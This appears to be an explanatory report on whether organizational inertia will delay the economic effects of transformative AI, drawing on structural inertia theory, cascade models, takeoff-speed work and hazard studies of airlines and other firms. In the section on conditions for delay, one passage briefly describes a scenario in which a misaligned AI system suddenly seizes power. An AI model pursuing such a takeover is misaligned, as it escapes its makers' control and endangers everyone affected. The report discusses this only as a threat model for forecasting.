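# Does Organizational Inertia Slow the Deployment of Transformative AI?

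## The question and the terms it needs

Organizational inertia is the tendency of established organizations to keep their structures and routines while the world around them changes. A bank or a hospital coordinates thousands of people through rules, contracts, software and habits, and a new technology seldom fits these without changes. Economic historians have used this inertia to explain why electric power took about four decades to show up in productivity figures. Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to follow the same pattern, with its economic effects arriving only as fast as companies and public bodies can reorganize their work, however capable the systems become.

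If that is right, governments, workers and safety researchers will have some time between the arrival of very powerful AI and the upheaval it causes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defend a strong version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect transformative economic effects to take decades, partly because there is a limit to how fast organizations and institutions can adapt. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called this kind of explanation "cope" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that firms make little use of AI outside coding because the models still lack abilities that most jobs require.

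Loose vocabulary makes the dispute harder to settle. Castellacci (2026) complains in *From the firm- to the application-level* that researchers often use "adopting", "using", "investing in" and "implementing" AI interchangeably, and rarely state which of these their data record. A firm that bought fifty chatbot licences and a firm that rebuilt its main business around AI can be put in the same category.

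### From available AI to changed output

There are five steps from an AI system coming on the market to a change in what an organization produces. An insurance company, for example, has *access* once its staff can open or buy the system. *Use by individual workers* begins when a claims handler pastes a long medical report into a chatbot and asks for a summary, perhaps without telling anyone. *Use in a business function* begins when the claims department buys the system, connects it to the claim files and expects everyone to use it, though the same people still handle the files in the same order. *Reorganized work* begins when that order changes. The system now settles simple claims from start to finish, people take the disputes, and the company rewrites job descriptions, approval limits and software to match. *Changed output* follows if the company then settles claims faster or more cheaply,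 or sells policies it could not offer before.

An organization can stop at any of these steps. Deployment means using AI in a way that changes what an organization produces or how it produces it. Adoption is the first step of deployment and covers any reported use of AI by a firm, however slight, so an insurer can count as an adopter if one claims handler uses a chatbot. Measured adoption therefore depends heavily on how a survey is worded. In figures that Castellacci cites, the share of US firms using AI more than doubles when the question covers any business function instead of only the production of goods or services.

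Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction between availability and use. A company can release a free AI product to everyone on the internet in a day, but people will still need time to change their habits and workflows and to learn where the product fails. They use "invention" for new AI methods and "innovation" for products built on them, both of which come before access. They call the broader social process by which adoption rises "diffusion", and it may require firms to change their structure if the technology is disruptive enough.

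The move from individual to organized use needs separate attention because a count of users doesn't show it. *Measuring AI innovation with trademark data* (2026) distinguishes scattered use by selected workers from systematic adoption by the organization, and treats the gap between them as a sign of bottlenecks inside firms. A case that Castellacci takes from the World Economic Forum illustrates the work involved. In 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant that the software company SAP sells to anyone, including KPMG's competitors. People who knew the firm had to work out which of three million documents were worth giving to the assistant. KPMG then applied it to the firm's record of past software migrations, about two hundred thousand pages. Castellacci uses the term "co-invention" for new applications that a firm builds from technology it did not create.

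A large firm can also be at several steps at once. For example, its software department may have reorganized its work while staff in its legal department only use chatbots privately. Castellacci concludes that researchers should study single applications and use those to build up a picture of the whole firm. The steps above likewise apply most clearly to one use of AI in one part of an organization.

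Three sources describe what AI can do as of December 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of real freelance projects that an AI completes at least as well as a professional. The model worked as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the same model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with important gaps. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the group's standard for an employee.

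Such systems could do a good deal of paid work that people still do. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) calls the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it the "capability overhang". The size of an overhang does not reveal its cause. Slow organizations may be responsible, but so may regulation or a missing ability that no benchmark measures.

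### Adaptation and selection

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market when a new technology arrives. An industry full of incumbents can come to use the technology through adaptation or selection. Adaptation happens when existing organizations change themselves, as when the old insurer reorganizes its claims department. Selection happens when new organizations appear and some organizations grow while others shrink or close. For example, the old insurer might change none of its procedures and gradually lose its customers to a company that has used software to settle most of its claims from the start. Statistics for the whole insurance industry could look much the same in both cases.

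The contrast is central to organizational ecology, a branch of sociology that studies whole populations of organizations through their foundings and failures. Its best-known theory, from Michael Hannan and John Freeman, gives selection the larger part because of structural inertia, the condition of organizations that reorganize much more slowly than their environment changes. (The word "adaptation" has other uses in writing on AI. Narayanan, in slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, makes it the stage that follows early adoption, whoever does the adapting.)

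Selection also takes time, so rigid incumbents will not necessarily be replaced quickly. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* argues that foundings, failures and changes inside firms are all slow, contrary to economic theories that assume competition sorts firms quickly. The pattern in an industry at any given moment may therefore be far from the one it will eventually settle into.

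### Transformative AI and two kinds of takeoff

Holden Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, to mean AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends on the AI's effect on the world, so a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. Luke Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (2019) reported that most people who encountered the definition imagined something far too small, on the scale of the "fourth industrial revolution" of popular discussion. To correct this impression, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being over recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than the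 change after any other event on the chart, including the Black Death and both world wars.

Transformative AI is AI *able* to change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not anyone has yet used it that way. The term has to describe an ability because this report asks about delay. If AI counted as transformative only once it had transformed something, transformative AI could never sit unused, and nothing could slow its deployment.

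People use "takeoff" both for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it and for the period in which its economic effects become very large. Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, is mainly concerned with ability. He measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. His full *Takeoff speeds report* calls the pace of such progress "capabilities takeoff speed" and distinguishes it from "impact takeoff speed", the time from AI having a significant effect on the world to its having a transformative one. One of his measures of impact takeoff speed is the time that economic growth takes to go from 5% to 20% a year.

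Economic takeoff can be slower or faster than takeoff in AI ability. If ability shoots up within a year but regulation and safety concerns keep the systems out of most workplaces and ease only over decades, economic takeoff is slower. But organizations might need less and less time to adopt each new generation of AI, perhaps because later systems do much of the integration themselves. The effects of several generations would then arrive close together, and economic takeoff would be faster than the growth in ability behind it. Davidson thinks economic takeoff is probably the more important of the two and the harder to forecast. His measures of impact leave out various possible delays, and organizational inertia may be one of them.

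### A test for "meaningfully slows"

To say that inertia slows deployment is to compare the actual world with one that lacks the inertia. Picture two histories of the same economy. One is the actual path, with firms as they are. In the other, every firm reorganizes at once whenever AI makes a better way of working possible, while law, capital, physical plant and AI ability stay as they are on the actual path. The difference between the two histories is the delay due to inertia. If *T*(*y*) is the date by which AI has raised total output by *y* percent, the delay at that level is

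*D*(*y*) = *T*<sub>actual</sub>(*y*) − *T*<sub>reorganized</sub>(*y*).

To give an example with invented numbers, if AI adds 10% to output by 2038 on the actual path but would have done so by 2033 with instant reorganization, inertia has delayed that gain by five years. The delay may differ across values of *y*. The first few percent might come late and the rest soon after.

How much a delay matters depends on what else happens in the meantime. A six-month delay would matter a great deal if AI went from human-level ability to far beyond it in a single year, but hardly at all if that took thirty years.

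Holding the other factors fixed separates the delays organizations cause from delays with other causes. A hospital waiting for the US Food and Drug Administration to clear a medical device waits just as long in both histories, so that wait doesn't count as inertia. Neither does a shortage of computer chips or the time needed to put up a building. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons for slow diffusion, including safety testing, regulation and knowledge that nobody in the organization has written down. Only some of these would count as inertia here, so a reader could accept their forecast that diffusion will take decades while attributing a modest share of the delay to organizations.

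Their example of electrification shows that the causes of delay can be hard to separate. Factory owners who installed electric motors gained little until they redesigned the whole factory's layout around the production line and changed how they organized work, hired and trained. The test excludes new buildings because they are physical plant. Reluctance to give up a familiar way of running the shop floor is plainly inertia. But the better arrangement was also unknown at first, and industry had to find it by experiment. In the imagined history, a firm reorganizes "at once" and skips this search, so the test counts the search as part of the delay, even though a newly founded factory would also have had to do some of it. The measured gap is therefore an upper limit on the delay that old structures alone cause.

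Holding AI ability fixed answers Patel's objection, or at least shows where it fits. If the models cannot yet do most jobs, a firm that reorganized around them tomorrow would gain little, so the two histories would nearly coincide and the delay due to inertia would be close to zero, however few firms used AI. Patel also argued, following the writer Steven Byrnes, that skilled immigrants find a place in the economy straight away and that AI with human-like abilities could do so too. On this view, a firm could take on such AI much as it takes on staff, without reorganizing first. The argument concerned AI that did not exist in December 2025, and Patel then expected it within a decade or two. He shortened his timeline sharply in November 2026, but low use of today's AI is still evidence of inertia only to the extent that today's AI could do more in the same firms if they changed.

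Davidson's report contains a less idealized version of the same comparison. He says AI can "readily" perform a task only if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and organizations could complete them within a year if they made them a priority. If a firm takes six years to make changes that meet this standard, and neither law nor a shortage of equipment delays it, the organization is responsible for about five of those years, since the standard already allows one.

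By design, the test holds AI ability fixed. In reality, faster deployment would bring AI companies more revenue, some of which would pay for better models. Slow customers may therefore delay the technology itself, in addition to the delay that *D*(*y*) measures.

### Three conditions for the delay to matter

Inertia can hold back an effect of transformative AI only if incumbents are slow, new firms don't overtake them first, and the effect has to come through ordinary firms.

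Whether a company is slow to adopt a technology depends on how fast the technology changes. A three-year reorganization is quick if the technology changes once in a generation, but far too late if it changes every few months. AI is now improving quickly. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2*, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier model from the same company, on tasks whose results a tester can check. A firm that designs a new workflow around one model may find it out of date before the staff have learned it.

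Even very slow incumbents would cause little delay if other firms quickly replaced them. The most likely challengers are AI-native firms, which build their product, their internal work or both around AI from their founding. Agent-native firms are AI-native firms in which AI agents do most of the operating work. An AI-native insurer, for example, has no old claims department to reorganize. If it wins the market within two years, output changes within two years, and the old insurer's rigidity hurts its shareholders and staff but hardly slows the economy. If it instead needs fifteen years to obtain licences and win customers' trust, most of the industry changes only as fast as the old insurer does for most of that time.

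The remaining condition depends on which effect someone has in mind. Cheaper insurance has to come from insurers, old or new. But an AI company can use its own models to speed up its research without any insurer changing, and a criminal can use an agent to break into computers the same way. Davidson's report describes an extreme case in which regulation prevents almost all economic effects of AI until a misaligned system, one with aims that its makers did not intend, suddenly seizes power, so nobody could have seen the takeover coming from growth figures.

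## Why established organizations change slowly

Hannan and Freeman set out the theory of structural inertia in a 1977 article and revised it in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). They argued that many pressures hold an organization in its existing shape. They agreed with most writers on organizations at the time that managers watch for threats and opportunities and change their organizations in response, but because of these pressures they doubted that such changes explain most of the variety among organizations.

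Organizational ecologists try to count every organization in an industry, including those that failed early. The Stanford Automobile and Manufacturing Co., a 1908 venture, collapsed before it made cars in any quantity. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2002), more than 1,600 other firms entered the car industry between 1900 and 1920 and then disappeared. Someone who studied only Ford and Chevrolet would see only firms that coped with change and might conclude that most do.

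### What holds an organization in place

*Organizational Ecology*, a short summary of the theory, lists eight pressures from the 1977 article, half of which arise inside the organization. One of these is money already spent. An insurer that has trained hundreds of claims handlers and bought software for them can't easily put either to another use. Because the old system is already paid for, a replacement has to cost less than keeping the old one running, whereas a new insurer compares the full cost of both. Another is that leaders don't know everything that happens in their organization, so they may not know what a change would disturb.

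Internal politics also slows change. A reorganization takes staff and budget from some departments and gives them to others. The departments that lose know it and lose at once, while the gains come later and are spread over the whole firm. Precedent also slows change, because people come to regard an agreed procedure as the right one. Opponents of a change can then appeal to principle, and some options never come up for discussion. Hannan and Freeman remarked that few research universities would respond to falling enrolment by giving up teaching.

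Other pressures against change come from outside the organization. Laws and taxes make it harder to enter some activities and to leave others. Information about the environment is hardest to get when conditions are unstable, which is when an organization needs it most. An organization may also lose legitimacy, the acceptance that brings it outside support, if it abandons what people expect of it. A strategy that works for one firm may fail once all its competitors copy it. The 1984 article also mentions exchange relations, because links with suppliers and partners are an investment that a firm is reluctant to give up.

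Hannan and Freeman wanted to explain why organizations keep their structure, so it mattered little to them whether the cause was a statute or a department head protecting their own authority. The delay *D*(*y*), by contrast, excludes the effect of statutes.

### Reliability and accountability

If organizations are so hard to change and so expensive to run, why do they do so much of the world's work? Besides the cost of producing something, an organization has to pay for recruiting, training, supervision and everything else needed to maintain it. A group of skilled people who came together for a single job would avoid much of this extra cost.

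Hannan and Freeman answered in 1984 that organizations have two abilities that such a group usually lacks. One is reliability, the ability to repeatedly deliver a product of predictable quality at a predictable time. The other is accountability, the ability to document decisions and reconstruct how the organization made them. Someone whose house has burned down wants an insurer that pays on the terms it promised. If the insurer refuses, a court will want to know who decided this and under what rule.

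Customers, investors, courts and regulators prefer reliable and accountable organizations, so organizations that lack these qualities fail more often. An organization can be reliable and accountable only if its structure stays much the same from day to day, with the same roles, powers and routines. Routines that staff repeat daily and regard as proper are also hard to change. Over the years, many of the looser organizations fail, and those that survive tend to be more rigid.

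On this account, inertia results from selection. The people in a rigid organization needn't be lazy or short-sighted, and its rigidity may be a side effect of what has helped it survive. This is more troubling for incumbents than the usual complaints about bureaucracy, because a firm can't simply remove the inertia and keep the benefits. But selection favours only what worked under past conditions. If an insurer has survived for forty years, its structure suited the conditions of those years, but AI may change those conditions by changing what customers can get elsewhere.

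Organizations become more reliable and accountable as they age and grow, according to *Organizational Ecology*. New organizations therefore face a higher risk of failure, which sociologists call the liability of newness, while staff are still learning their roles and outsiders have little reason to trust the organization.

### Changing the core

The theory applies to an organization's core features. In 1984, Hannan and Freeman named four: its stated goals, its form of authority and the terms on which people work for it, its core technology, and its marketing strategy, meaning broadly which customers it serves and how. They thought goals were the hardest to change and marketing strategy the easiest. Organizations change their other, peripheral features all the time. A university changes its textbooks every year with little trouble, but replacing a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training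 would be extremely difficult, because the curriculum determines how the university distributes its resources and what kind of place people think it is.

Changing the core is thought to raise the mortality hazard, the rate at which surviving organizations fail at a given moment. Old routines stop working before new ones are dependable, and outsiders who trusted the organization have to reassess it. In these respects, an old firm that changes its core faces the risks of a new firm. If it survives, it can become reliable again, and the hazard falls.

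As an invented example, suppose an established insurer has a 2% hazard of failure each year, while a new insurer's hazard starts at 10% and falls steadily to 2% over eight years. If the established insurer keeps its core unchanged, it has about a 15% chance of failing in that time. If it changes its core and takes on the hazard of a new firm, the chance is about 38%, so its managers have good reason to refuse. But if competitors with better technology raise the hazard of not changing to 8% a year, the chance of failure without the change is about 47%, and changing the core becomes safer. The theory is thus compatible with managers sensibly putting off a core change for years, then attempting it when the firm is already in danger.

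Much current use of AI does not change an organization's core. Lawyers who summarize documents with a chatbot keep the same clients, ranks and fees. But an insurer whose AI agents settle claims from start to finish has changed its core technology, and probably its form of authority, because someone has to decide what the agents may approve.

### Slow compared with what?

Hannan and Freeman measured inertia against the speed of the environment, so an organization can change and still be inert if its environment changes faster. The same firm can therefore be inert in one industry and flexible in another. In their 1984 article, they gave the example of semiconductors, where technology had changed so fast for twenty years that firms flexible enough for most other industries could not keep up.

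New organizations are part of the environment. People who see an opportunity can found a firm designed for it, and an existing firm is in trouble if they finish before it has reorganized. Hannan and Freeman concluded that, other things equal, existing organizations have more inertia the faster new ones can be built. For example, an insurer might need three years to rebuild its claims work. That is fast enough if a new insurer would need ten years to obtain a licence, hire staff and find customers. If AI cuts the ten years to one, the old insurer becomes highly inert without any change inside it.

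This theory predicts that incumbents will change slowly, but also that new organizations will replace them where these can form quickly. People who expect inertia to delay AI usually cite only the first prediction. Inertia in the relative sense can rise because founding a firm has become easy, and the industry as a whole may then change faster. Legal barriers to entry can hold back both incumbents and newcomers, because a licensing rule that keeps an old insurer out of new activities may also protect it from new insurers. Agent-native firms may be unusually quick to build, but they also need licences.

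### How one change forces others

The 1984 theory defined an organization's core by four features, but researchers who tested it counted a wide variety of other features as core. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, in *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003), called limiting the core to those four unfounded and proposed judging a change by how many further changes it forces.

Hannan and colleagues describe an organization as a set of units, such as departments, that each have to obey certain rules, some of them set by other units. When one unit changes the way it is organized, another unit's existing practices may break a rule. That unit then has to reorganize, which may put a third unit in breach, and so on until every unit complies again. They call this sequence a cascade.

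An insurer might have AI agents settle its claims. Its finance department has always required a named claims handler to approve each payment. Now that there is no handler to name, finance writes new approval limits for the agents and a new payment record. Internal audit used to check a sample of each handler's files, so it designs a new way to check the agents' decisions. Finance then changes the payment record, and audit has to start again. Somebody may then discover an old rule that any automatic payment system must have a duty officer at all hours, which everyone had forgotten because it had applied to nothing for years. Hannan and colleagues call such forgotten rules "hidden codes".

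Two quantities determine how long the cascade is likely to be. Let *p* be the probability that a change in one unit forces a change in a unit directly below it. The expected number of forced changes from a change in unit *u*, which the model calls the centrality of *u*, is

*c*(*u*) = Σ<sub>k≥1</sub> *p*<sup>k</sup> × (number of *k*-step paths leading down from *u*).

An organization's *intricacy* is the average centrality of its units, and its *viscosity* is the average time a unit takes to reorganize. Multiplying the centrality of *u* by viscosity gives the expected total time that units spend reorganizing after a change in *u*. If the change could begin in any unit, intricacy replaces centrality in this calculation.

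This example uses invented values of one half for *p* and six months for viscosity. The table compares three ways the insurer's departments might depend on one another.

| Which departments set rules for which | Forced changes expected after a change in claims | Total reorganizing time expected | Intricacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims for finance and for audit | 2*p* = 1.00 | 6 months | 0.33 |
| Claims for finance, finance for audit | *p* + *p*² = 0.75 | 4.5 months | 0.42 |
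| Claims for both, and finance for audit | 2*p* + *p*² = 1.25 | 7.5 months | 0.58 |

These totals add up the time of all units, even when they work simultaneously. The time on the calendar can differ. If finance and audit both have to change and neither depends on the other, they can finish together in six months. If audit has to wait for finance, they need twelve. (The article describes the top unit of a chain as more central than the top unit of a flat structure. Its own formula gives the opposite for any *p* below one, as the table shows, although the chain is still the more intricate.)

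Tight connections make reorganizing take much longer. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the most entangled of the three structures, the expected time rises from 7.5 months to almost 16. But *p* might be close to zero for an AI system that could take over an employee's duties without breaking any rule. Patel's comparison of advanced AI with skilled immigrants relies on *p* being that low. Whether it is depends partly on the AI's ability and partly on how many of a firm's rules assume that a person will sign, answer for or inspect the work.

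Hannan and colleagues link cascades to failure through missed opportunities. They assume that a unit misses more opportunities while reorganizing than during normal work, that missed opportunities leave the organization with fewer resources, and that having fewer resources raises its mortality hazard. It follows that changing structure raises the hazard more for an intricate, viscous organization than for a simple, quick one. This result compares two organizations that are both reorganizing. It does not show that either would have been safer keeping its old structure, because the model leaves out any benefits of the new one.

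General Motors, which decentralized in 1920, is an example of a firm that survived reorganization. Alfred Sloan, who later headed the company, recalled that nobody could deduce from the plan what the divisions would decide and what headquarters would coordinate. GM then had to work out its product and financial policies. Sloan thought the company's position was partly due to the mistakes its competitors, including Ford, were making at the time. If all the old insurers reorganize around AI in the same few years, they may likewise lose little business to one another, but they could still lose customers to a new firm that has nothing to reorganize.

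### Unforeseen changes and cultural resistance

Hannan, Pólos and Carroll extended their model with two properties, opacity and asperity. Opacity offers one explanation of why sensible managers begin a reorganization that may sink the firm. An organization is opaque when the people who start a change cannot see how other units depend on one another. Suppose the head of claims in the most entangled insurer knows that finance and audit both depend on claims, but not that audit depends on finance. The head will expect one forced change, when the true expectation is 1.25. The difference of 0.25 measures opacity as seen from claims, and it leads the head to underestimate how much the reorganization will involve. Unforeseen changes are also likely to take longer, because nobody has planned for them and they can't run alongside the rest.

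Asperity measures how far an organization's culture restricts its structure. It is the share of officially permitted arrangements that staff would regard as wrong. If management would allow eight ways of organizing claims and staff find six of them unacceptable, asperity is 0.75. Staff might object, for example, because software would refuse claims without a person looking at them. Higher asperity makes a forced change more likely to meet moral objections, and people fight longer over those than over technical ones. Staff may also present moral objections as technical problems, so that management spends months on the wrong problems. In the full model, expected reorganizing time rises with intricacy, opacity and asperity, and asperity adds more time when there are more forced changes to oppose.

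The three sociologists cite Xerox as a firm that misjudged how hard it would be to reorganize. In 1999 it merged 36 administrative centres for billing into three while also reassigning its sales force of 15,000 from geographical territories to industries. Billing errors multiplied, sales staff spent much of their time sorting out problems, and customers left. Within 18 months the new chief executive had lost the job. Xerox also faced strong new competition for its most expensive copiers at the time, so the reorganization may not have been the only cause.

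### The case for adaptation

Other schools start with an organization's choices and treat the environment as something managers can understand and partly control. According to performance feedback theory, which goes back to Richard Cyert and James March, an organization looks for new ways of working when its results fall below its target. This implies that organizations adapt, though not always early. A profitable insurer, for example, has little reason to look for a new way of settling claims until a competitor's AI starts to reduce its profits.

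Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's resource dependence theory holds that every organization needs things that others control, which gives those others power over it. Managers try to reduce that power by finding a second supplier, forming an alliance, buying the supplier or lobbying for a change in the law. An incumbent may therefore respond to AI by changing its environment. An insurer, for example, might buy a young competitor or ask regulators to require a human decision on every claim. It might survive either way, but the purchase could speed up deployment, while the regulation would slow it.

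The idea of dynamic capabilities, which David Teece, Gary Pisano and Amy Shuen put forward in 1997, conflicts most directly with the inertia theory. Firms differ in their ability to rebuild their skills and resources as markets change, and on this view they can develop and practise that ability. If so, a firm could have reliable routines for changing. Hannan and Freeman's argument holds only if reliability depends on keeping the same structure, so a firm that had reorganized successfully many times would be an exception.

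A firm can also put the new activity in a separate unit with its own rules, so that the cascade of changes never reaches the rest of the firm. Baring Brothers, an old British merchant bank, did this in the 1980s with a securities business that had its own management and offices and kept half its profits for its staff. The business grew fast, and before the October 1987 stock market crash it supplied more than two-thirds of the bank's profits. In 1992 the bank began merging the securities business with the rest of its operations. Reporting lines became so confused that it was unclear who supervised Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore who was also in charge of settling his own trades, and his losses bankrupted the bank in February 1995. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll blame the reorganization for letting the trades go unnoticed. An advocate of adaptation could reply that the separate unit had worked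 for years, and that better-run banks have merged with their securities arms and survived.

Both sides accept that adaptation and selection occur, and Hannan and Freeman wrote in 1977 that a complete theory would need both. The two sides disagree about how often established organizations manage to change their core in time, and how many fail in the attempt. Individual cases like General Motors and Barings cannot settle this, since anyone can pick an example of survival or failure. Settling it requires records of whole industries that include the firms that changed, the firms that did not, and the failures in both groups.

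## What studies of changing organizations found

Since the 1980s, researchers have tested the theory of structural inertia on records of airlines, newspapers, savings associations, charities, day care centres and other organizations. They asked whether organizations change more after an upheaval, whether they slow down with age, and whether changing the core makes them more likely to fail. Their results conflict, partly because of their statistical methods.

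### How a hazard model works

A study of this kind usually starts with a list of the organizations in an industry and the dates on which each one opened, changed and closed. The researcher then fits a hazard model, an equation for the mortality hazard at any moment:

*h* = exp(*b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …)

Each *x* is a fact about the organization, such as its size or the number of times it has changed strategy, and the researcher estimates each *b* from the records. Adding one to *x*<sub>1</sub> multiplies the hazard by exp(*b*<sub>1</sub>). A multiplier of 2 doubles the failure rate, and a multiplier of 1 leaves it unchanged. The researcher also includes organizations that are still open when the records end, because they have survived at least that long. Leaving them out would overstate the industry's failure rate.

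Suppose the hazard of failure is 5% a year. About 61% of organizations then survive for ten years, since exp(−0.05 × 10) is 0.61. If a change of strategy doubles the hazard for all ten years, only 37% survive. If it doubles the hazard for only two years, 55% survive. The harm from a change therefore depends on how much it raises the hazard and for how long.

The same equation can describe how often organizations change strategy, with a change as the event in place of a failure.

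### The liability of newness

The higher failure rate of new firms limits how fast they can replace old ones, because a firm that closes in its third year takes little business from its competitors.

Singh and Lumsden (1990) reviewed the evidence in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* and concluded that most of it supports the liability of newness. They also found strong support for a liability of smallness. Small organizations have more trouble raising capital and dealing with several levels of government, and they can't offer staff the long careers that a large employer can. Since most new organizations are small, the effects of age and size are easy to confuse.

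Among airlines, size seems to matter more than age. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) followed 136 US airlines from 1962 to 1985, and 62 of them failed. Large airlines failed less often than small ones, but after controlling for size, young airlines failed no more often than old ones. The result on age is uncertain because the records lacked airlines founded before 1926. If size is the main cause, a new firm can avoid much of the risk of failure by raising a lot of money at the start.

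Hidden differences in quality could produce the same pattern without any firm becoming safer. If half of all new firms are weak, with a constant hazard of 20% a year, and half are strong, with a constant hazard of 2%, the average hazard begins at 11%. The weak firms die off faster, so after ten years the average among the survivors is about 4.6%. Michael Hannan allowed for such differences in a 1988 study and still found that the hazard fell with age, so they are probably not the whole explanation. In some populations the hazard rises at first and falls later. Daniel Levinthal and Mark Fichman showed that a starting stock of resources can produce this pattern by protecting a new organization until the resources run out.

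The first organizations of a new kind may face an additional risk of failure. Organizational ecologists often find that failure rates fall as a new kind of organization becomes common and rise again once there are many competitors. Hannan attributed the initial fall to growing public acceptance. Lynne Zucker objected that researchers had counted organizations but never measured acceptance. The pattern also depends on the model, and disappeared when William Barnett and Terry Amburgey gave larger telephone companies more weight than small ones.

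New organizations tend to fail more often than older ones, a pattern called the liability of newness. This counts against rapid replacement of established firms, but a high average failure rate is little help in predicting how soon the best challengers will grow. If new firms fail more often mainly because many of them are weak, an industry could lose nine of its ten new firms and still be quickly taken over by the tenth.

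### Change after an upheaval

Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which US airlines could enter or leave the market and what they could charge. Congress then deregulated the industry, and Kelly and Amburgey looked for a sharp rise in strategic changes afterwards. They tracked when airlines went from carrying a single product, such as passengers or freight, to carrying several, or from several to one. They also tracked when airlines diversified into other businesses or sold subsidiaries.

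They found no burst of change after deregulation. In the model that accounts for each airline's past changes, deregulation made no clear difference to what airlines carried, and airlines changed what they owned much less often than before. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that airlines diversified about an eighth as often as before and sold off subsidiaries less than a twentieth as often.

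Kelly and Amburgey counted this against the inertia theory, which they took to predict more change after an upheaval. It could also be a sign of extreme inertia. Their own explanation is that deregulation created so many opportunities in flying that airlines stopped spending on other businesses. They also listed changes that their data did not cover, including hub-and-spoke routes, frequent-flyer programmes, complicated fares and lower pay scales for new staff. These changed the business of flying more than a decision to carry mail would have, so the study cannot show that the airlines did not change.

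Two studies from Toronto had conflicting results. Jitendra Singh, David Tucker and Agnes Meinhard followed 389 voluntary social service organizations from 1970 to 1982 and found more core changes during two periods of new legislation. Joel Baum followed 756 day care centres from 1971 to 1989 and found fewer core changes when capital became more expensive for small businesses. More expensive capital may give a day care centre a reason to change but also take away the means to do so. The same could be true of a firm that has already lost profits to a new competitor.

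### Age and the speed of change

Singh, Tucker and Meinhard at first found that the Toronto organizations changed every feature more often as they aged. Once the researchers allowed for the time since the last change, they found that changes to core features, such as the organization's sponsor, became rarer with age, while changes to peripheral features became more common. Among the airlines, older firms were less likely to narrow to one product or to diversify, but age had no clear effect on the other two changes. Strategic change at the day care centres peaked twice, once in an early phase and again much later.

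These studies count changes but don't measure their size. In *Age-Related Structural Inertia* (2015), Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos instead proposed measuring how far an organization moves in a year. They tried this on 61 biotechnology firms, using their patents from 1987 to 1994. Each patent cites earlier patents, which fall into 2,458 technical subclasses, and two patents are far apart if the patents they cite belong to different subclasses. A firm's speed is the distance between its whole collection of patents in one year and in the next.

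The firms slowed as they aged. Estimated speed was roughly 8.5 units at founding. Between the ages of five and ten, it fell by about 3.3 units when the researchers compared each firm with its younger self, but by only about 1.1 units when they compared different firms in the same year. The larger figure may include the effects of industry-wide changes over those years, because every firm ages by one year per calendar year.

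Some of the decline may also come from how they calculated speed. Their formula averages over the whole collection, including old patents that have not moved. If a firm adds one patent a year, each ten units from anything it has done before, the second patent moves the collection by five units and the tenth by only one, even though the firm is just as inventive. This problem is less serious because the three researchers adjusted for the number of patents and got similar results with other measures of speed. They called the exercise a proof of concept, and it assumes that a biotechnology firm's patents reflect its internal structure.

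An earlier analysis of the same firms, by Jesper Sørensen and Toby Stuart, makes this result easier to interpret. It found that older firms took out more patents than younger ones, but that these patents stayed closer to the firm's previous work. An old firm can therefore be very active while the kind of work it does changes slowly. Similarly, an old insurer might run dozens of AI projects that all improve its existing way of handling claims.

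### Survival after a change in the core

Kelly and Amburgey also found that none of the four strategic changes affected an airline's chance of failure. The table converts their estimates into hazard multipliers for each additional change, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Strategic change | Number of changes | Hazard multiplier | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing to one product | 20 | 0.85 | 0.46 to 1.56 |
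| Broadening to several products | 25 | 1.30 | 0.64 to 2.64 |
| Selling off subsidiaries | 10 | 2.05 | 0.69 to 6.11 |
| Diversifying into other businesses | 34 | 0.60 | 0.26 to 1.39 |

(The article labels its coefficients as standardized. If they are, each multiplier applies to a typical difference in the number of changes instead of to one change, and the ranges are just as wide.)

Every range includes 1, so the data are compatible with no effect. In two of the four cases, they are also compatible with a doubling of the hazard. With so few changes, the study could have missed effects large enough to ruin many airlines. But it's unlikely that every kind of change was very dangerous, since airlines that diversified failed, if anything, less often.

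Studies of other kinds of organizations had mixed results. In an earlier study of voluntary organizations, Singh, Robert House and Tucker found that changing the service area or the sponsor raised the failure rate, while changing goals or structure did not. Heather Haveman studied California savings and loan associations, which deregulation had allowed to expand beyond home mortgages. In a 1990 version of her study, three kinds of core change raised the failure rate and five had no detectable effect. Her 1992 article argued that a change can help an organization when it responds to an upheaval and builds on skills the organization already has. Including the airlines, five of the sixteen tests of core changes found a higher failure rate.

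In *Modeling Internal Organizational Change*, the sociologists Barnett and Carroll (1995) called the evidence "fragmentary and occasionally contradictory" and tried to make sense of it by separating the process of a change from its content. The process is how the organization moves from the old arrangement to the new one, which takes money and attention whatever the new arrangement is. The content is what is different afterwards, which may suit the market better or worse. An insurer might lose customers during two chaotic years of installing AI agents and then have lower costs than its rivals for decades. A study that reports one average effect combines the early disruption with the later savings.

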